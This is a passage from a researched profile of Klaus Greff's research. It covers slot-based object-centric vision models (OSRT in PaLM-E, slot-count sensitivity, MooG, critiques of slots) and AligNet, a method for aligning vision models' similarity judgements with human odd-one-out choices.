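*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested OSRT's slots on a practical task. It adapted a large language model to plan a robot's actions from images and text. Greff was one of 22 authors. A language model processes each word as a list of numbers, and PaLM-E inserts lists of the same length that describe what the robot sees. These can come from a vision transformer or from the contents of OSRT's slots. With OSRT, the prompt also numbers the objects so that the plan can refer to them individually.

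The comparison used a simulated tabletop with three to five coloured blocks. The model had to plan how to grasp a block, which might mean moving another one first, or how to stack one block on another. The results table gives success rates with 320 training examples per task and with the full data set.

| Input to the language model | Grasping, 320 examples | Stacking, 320 examples | Grasping, full data | Stacking, full data |
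|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state of each block | 55.9% | 49.7% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Vision transformer, block data only | 30.6% | 32.9% | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Vision transformer, plus web and other robot data | 74.1% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| OSRT slots | 82.5% | 76.2% | 98.1% | 95.7% |

The slots helped a great deal when examples were scarce, but hardly at all when they were plentiful. OSRT had also learned from images of the same environment, which may explain part of its advantage. A broadly trained vision transformer performed almost as well. The main version of PaLM-E, which controlled real robots in a kitchen and at a table, used a vision transformer and no slots.

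### How many slots

These models still needed the number of slots to be set in advance, even though the number of objects in a real scene is not given. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, studied what happens when the number of slots is wrong. Greff co-led the project, which Roland Zimmermann carried out during an internship that Greff and Kipf hosted.

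The usual score does not show whether a model merges objects or splits them, so they added two others, precision and recall. Precision is the share of pixel pairs grouped together by the model that belong to the same object. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same object that the model groups together. If a model cuts every object into two equal halves, its precision is perfect, but its recall is one half before a correction for chance.

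They tried 225 combinations of training and test slot counts on CLEVR, where 11 slots are enough for ten objects and the background. A model trained with about 11 slots performed well with more slots at test time, but did worse with fewer. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) reports the same pattern for a different slot model on real video.

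Choosing the wrong number of slots for training was more serious. A model trained with too many slots split objects into parts, such as the separate sides of a cube, while one trained with too few merged some objects and split others. Changing the number after training did not fix this. Reconstruction quality was only weakly related to the object score, so a user could not find the right number by looking for the best reconstruction. Hints in the first frame helped somewhat. Training on new views helped more, and recall then fell noticeably only when the number of slots was far too high, for example 48 where five were enough. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the parts of an object always change together when the camera moves, so splitting them does not help the model.

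### Moving Off-the-Grid

van Steenkiste, Zoran and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Off-the-Grid*, avoided the problem by giving up the rule of one slot per object. Greff, Kipf and Sajjadi were among the 16 authors. Most vision models tie each token, a list of numbers describing part of the input, to a fixed position in the image. When a car drives across the picture, its description passes from one token to the next. The new model, MooG, has 1,024 tokens with no fixed position, and each can follow a piece of the scene as it moves.

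MooG works in a loop much like SAVi's. It predicts its next state, generates the next frame from that prediction, and then corrects the state using the real frame. When the model instead generated the frame from the corrected state, it could copy the frame it had just seen, and the representation became considerably worse.

MooG was trained on ordinary videos, without labels or hints, in sequences of eight frames. On sequences of 36 frames, each token stayed with the same part of the scene as it moved, while the tokens of a comparable grid model stayed with the same part of the image. Van Steenkiste and colleagues report that MooG's representation beat those of self-supervised grid models such as DINO on a range of tasks and was competitive with specialised systems at tracking points. Its predictions blurred when motion was fast.

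MooG therefore learned from the kind of real video on which earlier slot models had failed. But its tokens cover small patches of surface, and the model does not represent which patches belong to the same object. It tracks things over time, which is part of the binding problem, while any system that uses the tokens must handle segregation itself.

### The case against slots

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) reports that the original form of Slot Attention failed to find meaningful objects in two standard photo datasets, regardless of the number of slots. The paper's model, DINOSAUR, succeeded by reconstructing the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of the pixels.

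Even the improved slot models face strong competition from general segmentation models, which learn to outline objects of any kind from large numbers of outlined examples. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on two Kubric data sets in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. On the more crowded data set, the best slot model scored 0.711 on the adjusted Rand index, while the segmentation models HQES and SAM scored 0.872 and 0.847. The gap was wider on a measure of how closely the outlines fit, where the slot model scored 0.299 and the other two scored 0.638 and 0.697. Unlike HQES and SAM, the slot model had the advantage of having trained on videos from the same data set.

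Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that finding objects is largely solved, and that one can simply cut out each object and encode it separately. In a test with misleading backgrounds, their image classifier was right 78.5% of the time with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from a slot model. Choosing which outlined object to classify remained difficult. They also criticize the field for producing little evidence for its central promises, such as learning from fewer examples.

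The comparison is decisive for anyone who needs outlines, but it does not answer Greff's original question of how to find objects without labels. The PaLM-E experiment is some evidence that slots help a model learn from fewer examples, though only for a handful of simulated blocks. In the same experiment, an encoder that received the true outline of every block succeeded in only 24.0% of grasping tasks and 14.7% of stacking tasks. This is not a fair test of cutting objects out, because that encoder had to learn from scratch, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues use pretrained encoders.

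In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), Tian, Yang and colleagues accept that slot models depend too much on low-level features and capture too little about what objects are, and they propose additions to correct this. *QASA* (2026), which describes Slot Attention as a mainstream approach, adapts the number of slots to address the weakness that Zimmermann and colleagues had measured. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies object representations to planning, where a system needs more than an object's outline because it has to predict what the object will do.

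## Matching vision models to human judgement, and Greff's present role, 2023 to 2026

Greff's work on slots concerned how a network divides a scene into objects. From 2023 he also worked on how a network relates one object to another, and on representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a model and a person, treat the same things as similar. For example, people think of a lizard as an animal, like a dog, but one standard image classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar.

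In AI safety, "alignment" usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, which is a separate problem from matching a vision model to human judgement. An image model can group lizards with dogs, as people do, and still be part of a system that does harm.

Greff was one of 29 authors of *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey that Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues posted in October 2023. The journal version, which dblp dates to 2025, has 33 authors. Six of them, including Greff, also co-wrote *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, which appeared in *Nature* on 12 November 2025. In that paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argue that vision models capture the similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, much better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. They propose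 a method called AligNet to correct this.

Lukas Muttenthaler, of the Technische Universität Berlin, started and led the project, partly during an internship at Google DeepMind. Greff was second author and, according to the contribution statement, helped to lead the project and "played a critical role in major parts", such as running experiments and creating figures. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind had a major part in supervising the work. Michael Mozer, who had sat on Greff's thesis committee, was another of the nine authors.

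### How AligNet works

The method uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model picks which of three images fits least with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a post on Google DeepMind's site, gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

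A model does not need to answer in words. The similarity S of two images is the dot product of their representations: multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The model keeps the most similar pair together, and the third image is the odd one out. The team also turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that images i and j form the closest pair is

P(i,j) = exp(S(i,j)/τ) / [exp(S(i,j)/τ) + exp(S(i,k)/τ) + exp(S(j,k)/τ)]

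where k is the third image and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the closest pair. Suppose that τ is 1 and that the similarities are 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the cat and the starfish, and 0 for the fox and the starfish. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The starfish is the likely odd one out, but the fox is a more plausible alternative than the cat. A simple right-or-wrong label would lose that information.

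The human judgements came from THINGS, an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It has only 1,854 images, one for each kind of object. Lampinen and Greff explain that a large model trained directly on so few images soon overfits them and loses much of what it had learned. AligNet avoids this in three steps.

The first step produces a teacher. The team took SigLIP-So400m, a vision model that had learned from images paired with text, and froze its weights. On top they trained a small adapter, which turns each representation x into

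x′ = Wx + b

A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, so that images that were close neighbours would stay close. Each choice in THINGS comes from only one person, so the team used a separate statistical model to estimate how people's choices would divide among the three options, and trained the adapter to match those estimates. The adapter raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the ceiling is about 66.67% because people disagree.

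In the second step, the teacher labelled new triplets of ImageNet images, giving three probabilities for each triplet. To make the triplets, the team sorted about 1.28 million images into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations, then drew two images from one cluster and the third from another. They made 10 million triplets and found that more did not help.

The third step trains other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the loss for one triplet is

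loss = Σ p · log(p / q)

The sum runs over the three pairs. For the triplet above, a student that gave every pair a probability of one third would have a loss of 0.27, and one that matched the teacher would have a loss of zero. Unlike the adapter, this step changes all of a student's weights, with a penalty for moving them far from their starting values.

Unlike most of Greff's earlier work, AligNet uses no slots and depends on human judgements, though it needs those judgements for only a fairly small number of images.

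### Agreement with people

To test the student models, Frieda Born and others on the team collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. The set includes coarse triplets, with images from three broadly different categories; fine triplets, with three images from one category; and class-boundary triplets, with two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when its choice matches the majority's.

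The detailed scores are in the supplement to the preprint, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title and later revised. The table gives accuracy before and after AligNet training. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

| Model | First trained on | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
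| ViT-L (larger) | Labelled images | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | Captioning images | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | Images alone | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Agreement between people | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

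The coarse judgements improved most, as the team had predicted. On these, every model ended above the 61.92% agreement between people. This is possible because a majority's choices are more consistent than one person's, so a model that predicts the majority well can beat the average participant. On fine distinctions, all the models stayed below the level of agreement between people, and DINOv1 did not improve. THINGS has one image per kind of object, so it contains no direct information about differences within a kind.

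A student might improve simply by copying a stronger model, so to isolate the effect of the human judgements, the team also trained students on labels from the teacher without its adapter, and so without the human data. ViT-B then reached 56.2% on coarse triplets, a gain of about 20 points, compared with 32 from the full method. DINOv2, which was stronger to begin with, fell from 57.4% to 49.4%. DINOv2's improvement under the full method therefore came from the human data, while much of the classifiers' gain came from the teacher's existing knowledge. The classifiers' reliance on the teacher was even clearer on fine distinctions, where the smallest classifier, ViT-S, scored 58.8% without the human data and 58.9% with it.

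The large synthetic data set also mattered more for some students than for others. An adapter like the teacher's, fitted directly to SigLIP, brought that model to 68.2% on coarse triplets, almost the same as the full method's 68.5%. Such an adapter helped the classifiers much less, and ViT-B reached only 41.0%.

The gains carried over to data that other researchers had collected by different methods. In one dataset, people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar things lay close together, and the correlation between ViT-B's similarities and those people's rose from 0.056 to 0.748. In another, people had rated the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 10. AligNet improved agreement with their ratings of animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables, which the team suspects are less common in THINGS.

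The aligned models also tended to be uncertain about the triplets that people took longest to judge. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response times was between 0.48 and 0.51 after training, and at most 0.18 before.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's general-purpose models that accept images and text on Levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets and 89.9% at class boundaries. They conclude in *Nature* that both models "substantially underperform" the AligNet models. That is true of the coarse triplets, but on fine triplets Gemini 2.5 Pro fell within the AligNet models' range of 58.9% to 62.9%. Google has since released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

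### Better performance on other tasks

Matching the models to human judgement also mostly made them better at recognising things. In one test, the team froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled image per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. In the best case, DINOv2's accuracy at distinguishing pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

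A representation in which all dogs lie close together should also help a classifier recognise dogs of breeds it has not seen. The BREEDS benchmarks test this, for example by training a classifier on some dog breeds and testing it on others. AligNet improved every model on all four benchmarks, and the weakest models gained the most. The teacher also improved when the team trained it on its own labels, and on one benchmark some students outperformed it. The team takes this as suggestive evidence that the human judgements contributed more here than the teacher's other knowledge did.

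Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The average gain across six variants of ImageNet was 2.6 points. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on images with noise or blur and on sketches, sculptures and other renditions. This fits the team's explanation that AligNet gives models clearer concepts, which would not help with damaged or stylised pictures.

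Muttenthaler and colleagues call AligNet's gains in robustness comparable to those of the best methods designed for that purpose, but their table supports a narrower claim. On ImageNet-A, a plain ViT-B classifier scored 15.2% after AligNet. Classifiers of the same size scored 8.8% after adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, and 50% after learning from images paired with text. AligNet can also be added to models that learn from such pairs, and one of these, SigLIP, scored 37% with AligNet. The comparison figures come from another group's survey, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

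### Limits and later research

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for the context of a judgement or for relations more complicated than the similarity of two images. They also note that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures, whereas AligNet learns from pooled choices. They add that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

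In April 2026, several of the same researchers, without Greff, took up the problem of context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, use the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no context, a model may pair the two vehicles and reject the dog. People who saw the three alongside a picture of a deer rejected the canoe, because the other two images contained animals. A fixed representation cannot give both answers. The new model therefore calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

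s(i,j | c) = x(i)ᵀ A(c) x(j)

where A(c) is a table of weights computed from the context image. A deer increases the weight of the features that distinguish animals. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored context. It helped AligNet models as well as ordinary ones, which confirms that the limit was real.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) provides further evidence that the basic method works. It compares nine AligNet models with the original models they were based on. The aligned models agreed with human odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the originals. Although AligNet's training used no brain data, the aligned models were also somewhat better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with an average correlation of 0.404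 instead of 0.352.

According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies had found that matching human similarity judgements helps a model retrieve related images but may make it worse at telling classes apart. AligNet's overall record on classification is good, but the small losses of the SigLIP models show that it does not help in every case.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people by their mistakes rather than by similarity, using images unlike those the models trained on. People's mistakes agreed with one another far more than with those of any tested model. A model could do well on Levels and still fail in ways that people would not.

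### Greff's public statements and present post

Greff's clearest public statement about alignment is his 11 November 2025 post with Lampinen. They describe AligNet as "a step towards building more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems" and add that "more alignment work remains to be done". They use "alignment" to mean agreement with human judgements of similarity. They write that the aligned models are more robust, are better at learning new categories from a single image, and have a form of human-like uncertainty.

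The experiments support the claim about robustness, with the exceptions already described. The evidence for trustworthiness is less direct. A model whose uncertainty matches people's may be easier to rely on, but the team did not test whether people using the models trusted them more, or had better reason to. The post says that human alignment makes for "better vision models overall", which is fair as an average. The Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) goes further, saying that the models showed no loss in performance, but the supplement's results for SigLIP contradict this.

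General searches on Greff's name found no public statement about AI risk or governance.

The *Nature* paper and the journal version of the survey are the newest works in dblp's list as of 3 February 2026. The latest evidence that Greff works at Google DeepMind is a 4 February 2026 copy of BIFOLD's page on Greff, which gives no job title.
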